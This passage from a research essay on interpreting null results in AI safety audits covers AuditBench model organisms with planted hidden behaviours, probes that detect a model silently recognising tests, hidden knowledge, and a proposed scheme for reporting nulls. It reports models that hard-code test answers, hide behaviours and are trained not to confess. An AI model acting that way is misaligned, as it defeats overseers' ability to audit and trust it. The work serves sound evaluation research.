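The agent also failed to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. A tool that breaks activations into interpretable features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. Petri's summaries of another model directly described its growing enthusiasm, but the agent mistook this for sycophancy.

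A laboratory therefore can't assume that an audit is as sensitive as the tool it uses. The positive control has to include whoever interprets the tool's output. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap may narrow as agents become more capable, which is another reason to repeat the control when the auditor changes.

### Checking probes for silent test recognition

A behaviour like deference is a fixed feature of an AuditBench model, but whether a model recognises that it is being tested may vary from prompt to prompt. To check whether a probe detects this recognition, researchers need a label for each prompt showing whether the model took it for a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to provide these labels. The model puts a section sign (§) in its answer when it takes a prompt for an evaluation, and its reasoning seldom mentions being tested.

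How often the sign appears depends strongly on what the model is told. It appeared in fewer than 1% of answers when the instructions said that the conversation was not an evaluation. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5.0% of answers normally and 94.3% when the instructions said that the model was being evaluated. The sign is less reliable for longer tasks with tools, where its rate stayed below 7% even with that instruction.

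Without a statement either way, the sign appears mostly on questions that look like an exam. It appeared in 99.7% of answers on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. It also tended to appear on prompts where the original model's output had described the question as looking like a test (rank correlation 0.42), but not on those where the output had expressed suspicion that the user was testing the model (−0.09). A probe that detected only this suspicion could therefore work perfectly and still score badly when the sign is used as the label.

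Donnelly and colleagues tried ten probes and two other kinds of internal measurement. The Jacobian Lens converts activations into probabilities for words, including words about evaluation. An Activation Oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The table shows how well the best version of each separated answers that would contain the sign from those that wouldn't. A score of 0.5 is chance level.

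| Prompts | Probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations (WildChat) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning problems (BBH) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Harmful requests with cues of testing (EvalAwareBench) | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Agent tasks edited to hint at testing (Triggers) | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

Even these modest figures overstate performance, because the researchers picked the best of many versions after seeing the results. The BBH scores are also suspect because prompts in that benchmark begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the sign with a score of 0.973. One probe scored 0.931 on BBH but slightly below chance on the other three sets, so a laboratory that used only BBH as its positive control would have approved it.

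That probe was built from pairs of prompts that openly described either a test or real use, and it did not carry over to prompts where the model had to work out which it was facing. Heidari and colleagues used prompts from the same earlier study, so a weak probe may partly explain why they found so little connection between probe scores and remarks about testing. Donnelly and colleagues had also fitted every method to the original model, and further training may have changed how the model represents tests. The timing of the readings may matter too. They worked best just before the model began to reason, when it might not yet have recognised anything, but later readings were mostly no better.

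A rough calculation shows that a null from such a measurement is weak evidence. Suppose the measurement's values for prompts with and without recognition follow bell curves of equal width, and the threshold is set to give false alarms on 5% of unrecognised tests. A measurement with a score of 0.72 then catches only about 20% of the cases in which the model recognises a test. A null has a likelihood ratio of about 0.84, which lowers a 50% belief that the model recognises the test to 46%. Internal measurements therefore need positive controls as much as written answers do.

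### Is a planted property like a natural one?

Critics of these controls object that a planted property may be easier to find than one that arises by itself. Sheshadri and colleagues, who deliberately trained each behaviour into its model, acknowledge this problem. Such narrow training tends to change a small, readable part of a model's representations. A tendency that developed gradually throughout training might leave no such trace.

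Evidence from 2026 suggests that model organisms are often abnormal in other ways too. One research team compared a range of them with the models they came from and found that most had become less consistent in their preferences and worse at following instructions, even when their MMLU scores held up. Some of the smaller AuditBench models, built on Qwen, also repeated parts of their training text. Of 18,584 replies, 15.2% mentioned the fictional model or company described in that text. In a sample of 300 of these replies, 41% had no connection with what the user had asked, and about half of those also stated the hidden behaviour as fact.

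An auditor can exploit such leaks. Another team searched for text to which a model organism assigned a much higher probability than an ordinary model did. They reported that an agent given this text identified 73% of AuditBench's behaviours, more than with any other tool. The team warned that a future deceptive model would not leak in this way, so the 73% could badly overstate the tool's sensitivity to such a model.

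One of AuditBench's developers replied that the Qwen models' reasoning was probably broken because they had been trained without reasoning, and that the main results came from the Llama models. This explains the broken reasoning better than it explains the leaks. Another reader thought most of the organisms were about as good at being assistants as before, but that their hidden behaviours were too conspicuous for a demanding audit. That largely concedes the criticism where estimating sensitivity is concerned, because a test that detects conspicuous behaviours may miss subtler ones.

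If planted cases are easier to detect than natural ones, the measured sensitivity is an upper limit on the sensitivity to natural cases, and failing the control is more informative than passing it. This makes the weak results on test recognition more worrying, because Donnelly and colleagues consider their setting easy in several respects. But planted cases aren't always easier. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, while a model that picked up a habit of flattery by accident might admit to it immediately.

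The best available check is to plant the property in several ways and report the results separately. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession, but 22.2% for models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training. Someone auditing a new model doesn't know which group it resembles, so the lower figure is safer to use when a null would be reassuring.

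### Comparing several measures of one property

Researchers can also measure the same property in several ways and see whether the results agree. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, did this for factual knowledge. They say that a model knows a fact to the extent that it ranks right answers above wrong ones:

$$K=\frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of one right and one wrong answer}}.$$

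The result depends on where the scores come from. External scores use the probabilities the model gives to words, either the probability of writing an answer or of saying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Internal scores can use the model's activations. By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a higher $K$ than every external score.

Researchers asked Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. (BMW makes an engine called the B58.) Two of the candidate answers were right and four were wrong, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The model's probability of writing each answer ranked three pairs correctly, its probability of "True" ranked five correctly, and a probe ranked all eight correctly.

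The study covered three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. The probe gave a higher $K$ than the best external score did in every comparison. The relative difference averaged 40%, like that between 0.5 and 0.7, and was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never gave it in 1,000 attempts. The rule of three would put the model's rate of giving that answer below 0.3%, but this bound applies only to what the model will say.

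Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that much supposedly hidden knowledge is already present in a model's output probabilities. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.964, but the difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" did nearly as well, at 0.887. Because the model favoured "yes" more strongly for valid conclusions, moving the threshold for answering "yes" raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage was only 0.008.

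Villuri and colleagues compare the model's output scores with a probe to diagnose a failure. If the output scores separate right from wrong, the threshold is in the wrong place. If only the probe does, the model represents information that its answer doesn't convey. Neither measure separated them well when the small model had to track an ant through four to six moves on a grid (0.54 and 0.58). Strictly, this is another null result, because the probe can read only information arranged in a simple linear way, though Villuri and colleagues treat it as absence.

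A misplaced threshold can't explain the 40% gap. Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question, so adding the same amount to every score would leave the ranking unchanged. They also included output probabilities among their external scores. The two studies used different tasks, and it may be easier for a model to convey whether a conclusion follows than to recall who made a bus.

A better objection is that the probe had training that the external scores did not. It was trained on labelled answers to other questions of the same four kinds, about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and may have learned what right answers tend to look like. Villuri and colleagues found such a case when models wrote their own conclusions. Ten simple features of the visible text, such as its length, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did, because the models' wrong answers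 were often fragments. Answers that are short names offer fewer such clues. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) mentions another study in which predictors trained on past answers from several models did about as well as probes built for one model. If an outside predictor can match a probe, the probe's success is weak evidence that the model has special information about its own correctness.

### Does the model use what a probe can read?

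In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), small models that process nested brackets did not use everything that probes could read from them. Probes could read the brackets' nesting depth, the distance between them in the nested structure, and which open bracket had to close next. Removing the directions that carried depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, while blocking the model's access to the bracket that had to close next made performance collapse. The interventions were of different kinds, so the comparison is imperfect, but the depth and distance readings evidently did not depend on anything the model needed.

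Larger models show a similar mismatch. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a probe for truthfulness into separate features and switched some of them off. Switching off features chosen partly for how active they were changed the model's behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as switching off those that most closely matched the probe's direction.

A probe can also miss information that a model uses, which matters more for null results. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count from the activations that represented the objects, but swapping those activations between images changed the model's answer. In the final layer, probes read the count easily, but swapping had no effect.

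Similarly, in the model that writes section signs, the probe did slightly worse than chance at predicting the sign in real conversations, but when Donnelly and colleagues pushed the activations along the probe's direction, the sign appeared in 37.5% of answers instead of 14.8%. Successfully steering a model along a probe's direction therefore does not show that the probe can detect the behaviour.

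As with davinci3's grammar, whether this undermines the case for hidden knowledge depends on what is being claimed. A well-controlled probe can show that a model's activations distinguish the right answer from the wrong ones, but not that the model can answer the question. Gekhman and colleagues raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7% by taking the answer the probe scored highest from each set of 1,000, but the probe, not the model, made that selection.

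Getting a model to act on information is better evidence that it can use it. When Villuri and colleagues showed Qwen3-0.6B four worked examples, it stopped saying yes to everything and got about 82% of the conclusions right. This required no access to its activations. Its ranking of the conclusions changed much less than its threshold for saying yes, so most of the information had probably been there before. Gekhman and colleagues asked each question in only one wording, so nobody knows whether a different prompt would have produced the answers that the models didn't give in 1,000 attempts.

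## How should a report separate a measured null from an untested property?

Researchers can turn even a careful null result into a claim of absence when they write it up. In *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research*, Farrar, Vernouillet and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens in the study of animal minds, where researchers also have to infer hidden abilities from behaviour. They collected 283 articles whose titles or abstracts made negative claims based on non-significant tests, and classified the claims by their wording. They counted "the groups did not differ significantly" as correct and "the groups did not differ" as a claim of no effect.

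| Where the claim appeared | Claims examined | Claims of no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Titles | 44 | 37 (84%) |
| Abstracts | 278 | 174 (63%) |
| Results sections | 276 | 113 (41%) |

(The article's own abstract gives the middle figure as 64%.)

Many authors evidently knew the correct wording and then dropped it, since they described 119 results as non-significant in the results section but reported 67 of them as "no effect" in the abstract. Farrar and colleagues suspect that word limits and the appeal of a bolder claim led to the change.

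They also caution that loose wording may not reflect a mistaken belief. "No difference (p > 0.05)" may be shorthand that author and reader both understand, and authors hedged 45 of the 63 wider conclusions in their abstracts with words such as "suggest". But the non-significant p-values included more low values than expected if no effects existed. This is consistent with many of the studies having been too small to detect real effects. If so, "no effect" was sometimes false as well as loosely worded.

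Murphy, Merz and colleagues (*Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, 2025) read the discussion sections of 599 articles published in ten journals in 2009, 2015 and 2021. They estimate that 81% of psychology articles that discuss a non-significant result treat it as showing no effect (interval 76% to 85%). About 58% make the claim about people in general and not just the study's participants. Only about 5% explicitly raise the possibility that the effect exists and the study failed to detect it. None of the 599 stated the smallest effect that would have mattered.

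The 81% is probably an overestimate. When an article contained several relevant statements, the researchers chose the one that best revealed what its authors thought, and this was often the mistaken one. Two coders agreed on whether a statement was a mistake only 79% of the time, and the lead researchers settled the rest. The two studies also disagree about a very common phrase, "we did not find an effect", which Farrar and colleagues count as an error and Murphy and colleagues count as correct. If specialists can't agree on what that phrase means, readers can't judge the strength of a null result from careful phrasing alone.

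Neither study included AI papers or the system cards that developers publish with new models, so their percentages don't show how often AI researchers make the same mistake. The mistake may also take a different form in AI research. Bean and colleagues found that few benchmark papers use any statistical test to compare models, so a zero can appear in a table without anyone having called it non-significant.

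### "Not detected", with a limit

Analytical chemists have a standard way to report a null. A laboratory that finds no lead in a water sample writes "not detected" with a detection limit, such as 1 microgram per litre. If it did not test for lead, it writes "not analysed".

One common way to set the limit starts with samples known to contain no lead. Their readings still vary a little, with a standard deviation of, say, $\sigma = 0.3$ micrograms per litre. If the laboratory reports lead only when a reading exceeds $1.645\sigma$, or about 0.5, it will raise a false alarm on 5% of lead-free samples. The detection limit is then the amount of lead that it would miss only 5% of the time. If readings vary equally at all these levels, that amount is

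$$1.645\sigma + 1.645\sigma = 3.29\sigma,$$

or about 1 microgram. Water with half a microgram would be missed about half the time, so "not detected" is good evidence against 1 microgram but weak evidence against 0.5.

Reports on some language model tests can copy this directly. If the 520 prompts in AdvBench were independent, a model that gave harmful answers to 0.6% of such prompts would give at least one about 95% of the time. A table could then list a run with no harmful answers as "not detected, limit 0.6%". If the 520 prompts were equivalent to only 153 independent ones, the limit would be about 2%.

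Test recognition is harder to quantify because it has no unit, and nobody can prepare a model with a known amount of it. The best substitute is to describe the planted case that the test caught, so that readers can judge whether the property in question is likely to be weaker or better hidden than the planted one.

### Labels and guidelines that already exist

*VERITAS* (Stoffl, Wiestler and Paetzold, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that tests hypotheses about medical images, such as whether one kind of brain tumour tends to be larger than another. A program gives each result one of four labels. A significant result in the predicted direction is "supported", and one in the opposite direction is "refuted". A non-significant result is also "refuted" if the study had at least 80% power to detect the smallest effect that would matter, and "underpowered" if it had less. A result is "invalid"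 if the data can't address the hypothesis or the analysis fails. The agents write their own conclusion without seeing the label, so a reader can check one against the other.

One of their hypotheses compared 13 patients who had a particular genetic change with 86 who did not. The comparison had 38% power and found nothing significant. A system that could answer only yes or no would have called the hypothesis false, while VERITAS labels it "underpowered". The null is still weak evidence against the hypothesis. With a 5% false-positive rate, its likelihood ratio is about 0.65, enough to lower a 50% belief to 39%. Stoffl and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they say that a null with so little power provides essentially no evidence against a hypothesis.

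The label "refuted" is more misleading. At exactly 80% power the ratio is 0.21, which lowers a 50% belief only to 17%. Moving from 79% to 80% power changes the label but hardly changes the evidence. The rule also doesn't account for how close the result came to significance. In a study with 80% power, the smallest effect that matters is about 2.8 times the standard error (the typical size of the error in the estimate). An estimate of 1.9 standard errors just misses significance, so the label is "refuted". But that estimate is about four times as probable if the true effect is the smallest that matters as it is if the true effect is zero. An equivalence test would avoid this mistake because it takes the estimate into account.

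A mechanical label can also be wrong because the numbers behind it are wrong. VERITAS had a false-refutation rate of 24.2% when it ran on small local models and 12.6% when it ran mainly on GPT-5.2. Stoffl and colleagues trace the higher rate to poor code, which produced null or meaningless statistics for hypotheses that the data supported. Power calculations can't catch this, so the code needs a positive control too. The label "invalid" is ambiguous because it covers both a question that the data could never answer and an analysis that crashed. A crashed analysis is worth rerunning, but rerunning won't help if the data can't answer the question.

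Guidelines can tell researchers what to report instead of assigning a label to the result. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives 33 guidelines for trials that compare people who have access to an AI system with people who don't. It warns against treating a non-significant result as no effect without information about power and precision. Under these guidelines, researchers should report the estimate, its confidence interval and the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect. They should also state beforehand how they expect the AI system to help and what might prevent it from helping, because a null is otherwise very hard to interpret. They shouldn't look for new measures after the planned ones produce null results.

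These rules would transfer well to tests of a model's own behaviour, which the guidelines don't cover, but the rule on significance thresholds needs care. Under the guidelines, researchers need a p-value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, to claim a new effect. This prevents false alarms but also leads to more missed effects. A trial with 80% power at the usual threshold has only about 50% at the stricter one, and would need about 70% more participants to get back to 80%. The guidelines include advice to allow for this when planning a trial, but a reader who sees "80% power" needs to know which threshold it refers to. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

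### Two nulls with their limits attached

A good report of a null lists the other explanations the researchers have excluded and those they haven't. Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM*, does this for the study of written theories that had no positive control. The main measure was a ratio, so a denominator close to zero could have distorted the result, but Panossian found no such cases in the part of the study with the clearest null. The programs might also have left the relevant outputs unchanged whatever the format. A check for this failed in 60 of 64 audits, but one of the five theories caused most of the failures and no theory failed every audit.

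A third problem remained. The measure depended on matching programs written by one model with programs written by another, and in most parts of the experiment the matches weren't one-to-one. Panossian therefore reports a null result with two explanations ruled out and a third still possible, so a reader who wants to challenge the result can start with the matching.

Panossian also keeps a technical fault separate from the scientific result. The files for one stage carry the flag "INVALID" because three runs had to start again after a local check of some stored files timed out, but all 320 samples were complete and undamaged. The paper lists the flag, the state of the data and the scientific verdict in separate rows, so readers have no reason to mistake the timeout for a failed experiment or discard good data.

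Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Gains* how large a sample their comparison needed. They trained an open model, Qwen3-8B, on its own answers to maths problems, and counted which problems it learned to solve and which it stopped solving. A pilot with 112 problems produced only 24 such changes, but they needed about 249 changes per method to tell two training methods apart. They therefore list "the two methods do not differ" among the wrong conclusions that the pilot would have led to.

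Xu and colleagues are also careful with zeros. When the untrained model failed a problem in all 128 attempts, they called the problem "base-unreached" rather than unsolvable, and put the model's success rate on it at no more than 2.3%. After self-training, the model still solved each of these problems at most once in 128 attempts. They conclude that training had not raised the success rate on any of them above roughly 2.4%. That is a little too strong, because a model with a 2.4% success rate on a problem would still solve it at most once in 128 attempts nearly a fifth of the time.

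Their safety check was less conclusive. In three measurements, the model's rate of refusing harmful requests fell by 1.5, 11.5 and 0.5 percentage points. They report that any change is smaller than about 11 points, not that there was no change, and say the result doesn't show that the training method is safe. That limit looks too low, because one of the three falls exceeded it.

### Five possible entries

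These practices can be combined into a scheme with five entries for a table of models and properties, though the scheme is a proposal, not an established standard. If the safety team with the table of Alder, Birch and Cedar adds two more models, Dogwood and Elm, the table's column for test recognition could read as follows.

| Entry | Minimum information | Model sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | The rate of the sign with an interval, and its rate in a control | "Graders marked a remark about being tested in 41 of Dogwood's 300 staged conversations (14%, interval 10% to 18%) and in 3 of its 300 ordinary ones." |
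| Measured null | The number of trials, the upper bound on the rate of the sign, the known cases used as controls, and how many of them the test caught | "Graders marked no such remark in Alder's 300 staged conversations (upper bound 1%). With one copy trained to recognise tests, they marked 90 of 100 staged conversations and 2 of 100 ordinary ones." |
| Uninformative null | The number of trials, the result, and the test's sensitivity or a statement that nobody knows it | "A keyword search flagged none of Birch's 300 staged conversations. Nobody has tried the search on a model known to recognise tests." |
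| Invalid run | The check that failed, when the testers set it, and whether they will repeat the run | "A length limit cut off Elm's replies in 212 of 300 conversations. We had set a maximum of 15 in advance, so we draw no conclusion and will repeat the run." |
| Untested | The form of the property, and where and when the team looked for a test | "We searched the developer's reports and published papers up to October 2026 and found no test of whether Cedar recognises staged conversations." |

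To choose an entry, the team asks whether anyone ran a relevant test and whether the run passed its checks. If so, they ask whether the sign appeared more often than in the control. If it didn't, they decide between the two kinds of null by looking at how well the test detected known cases.

"Detected" needs a control because some tests find signs in everything. Xu and colleagues examined a common rule, which says that a model has gained a new ability if it solves a problem at least once after training and never solved it before. They applied the rule to two evaluations of the same untrained model. It appeared to have gained 7 of the 25 problems that it hadn't solved the first time, each through one lucky answer. Requiring two right answers removed all seven. But when they made 110 such comparisons, the stricter rule still reported false gains for 5.8% of the problems, so one clean control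 had not been enough. (They call the result of such a comparison a "measured null", which is a different use of the term.)

A report has to describe the control behind a measured null because the result covers only properties that resemble the one planted in the control. The 90 in Alder's entry came from a single trained copy, so it counts as one planted case. A laboratory that planted the ability in 20 different ways should report how many of the 20 copies the test caught and describe the ones it missed.

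Labelling a run "invalid" keeps technical failures from being reported as findings. When Xu and colleagues trained their model on a larger model's answers, it picked up the larger model's long-winded style, and the share of its answers that hit the length limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3%. The scoring treated answers without a conclusion as failures, so the most effective training method appeared to destroy the most ability. Xu and colleagues left those losses out of their analysis of what the model could do. Researchers have to check welcome results in the same way, or they will discard only the runs that disappoint them.

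When a team marks a property "untested", it should say where it looked for tests, because someone may have run one without publishing it. In *The hidden side of animal cognition research*, Farrar, Ostojić and Clayton (2021) surveyed 210 researchers, who often said studies had gone unpublished because the results were negative or inconclusive. If AI laboratories also leave such results unpublished, some properties marked "untested" will have a null result that nobody outside the laboratory has seen.

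### Four earlier results, sorted

| Result | Entry | What the entry should say |
|---|---|---|
| Ferrara's eight models, when asked whether their computation had been altered | Measured null | The yes-or-no answers did no better than chance. A specially trained copy of one model got every trial right, so sensitivity for the other seven is an inference. |
| Llama-3.1-405B, with two injected concepts | Uninformative null | The model reported no injection in 400 trials. The researcher described no run of the same set-up on a model known to pass. |
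| The first leak that Opoku and Banahene planted in ARC | Invalid run | Training did not raise accuracy on the leaked questions, so the attempt gives no estimate of the audit's sensitivity. |
| Sentience in the models that Kaiser and Enderby questioned | Untested | The study tested whether the models represented their denials as false, not whether they were sentient. |

The last row is the easiest to get wrong, because Kaiser and Enderby did obtain a null, with a positive control, on the closely related question of whether the models' denials were truthful. That null belongs in a separate row. VERITAS's rules would classify a question that the data can't answer as "invalid", but nothing went wrong with Kaiser and Enderby's run, and repeating it wouldn't show whether the models were sentient.

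Ferrara's result also needs more than one row, because one model's confidence ratings gave a positive result but its yes-or-no answers gave a null. With a single row called "introspection", the team would have to omit one of these two sound results. Rows should therefore name the outcome variable as well as the property.

### Longer reports and disputed limits

All this makes reports longer. A developer that tests 10 models for 30 properties has 300 cells to fill, and few readers want a paragraph in each. The developer can put a short form in the table, such as "not detected, limit 1%, caught 18 of 20 planted cases", and the details in an appendix. The short form needs to include the numbers because a qualification can easily get lost between the results and the summary, as it did in articles that Farrar, Vernouillet and colleagues studied.

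The extra work can be cheap. Xu and colleagues priced the controls for seven errors in their own study. Three cost nothing because they reused existing data, and the other four cost about $400 in total. But they used a small model, and planting a property in a large one in 20 different ways would cost far more. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* acknowledges that some teams will struggle to meet its requirements, but argues against a reduced version because the guidelines depend on one another. The five entries are easier to adopt in part. A team that can't afford a positive control can still accurately label its result an "uninformative null" at no cost.

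People will argue more about thresholds than about length. One result in Panossian's study moved in the predicted direction, and the plan required the distance between programs to fall by at least 0.15. It fell by 0.52 when measured on the raw values but by only 0.07 when measured on their ranks. The plan did not specify which figure gave the right size. Panossian had required the result to pass both ways, so the verdict was "not supported", but someone who had planned to use only the raw values could have reported that this measure passed.

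Teams can have the same kind of dispute about the line between a measured and an uninformative null. One team might accept a test with 80% sensitivity, while another might insist on 95% because missing the property would be dangerous. They don't have to agree if the entry gives the sensitivity and false-positive rate, because readers can then apply their own standard. A team that wants a fixed line should choose it before testing, when it doesn't yet know which label it would prefer.

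The scheme also gives people a respectable way to dismiss results they dislike. In the 2021 survey, 78.5% of the animal researchers said they sometimes or often hoped for one result over another, and some studies had gone unpublished because their findings cast doubt on "preferred" theories. Someone convinced that Alder recognises tests could call its measured null uninformative, or say the real ability remains untested.

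A critic can legitimately call Alder's null uninformative only with evidence that the graders would miss the ability, such as a planted case that they fail to catch. To call the ability untested, the critic has to name a form of it that the 300 conversations didn't cover, such as recognising a test during hours of work on a computer. The report then gives that form its own row, marked "untested", and leaves the measured null where it was.

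Developers may instead be tempted to leave a property untested when they expect bad news, because "untested" sounds less worrying than "detected". The team can make this harder by publishing the list of properties before testing begins, so that none can be dropped from the final table unnoticed.
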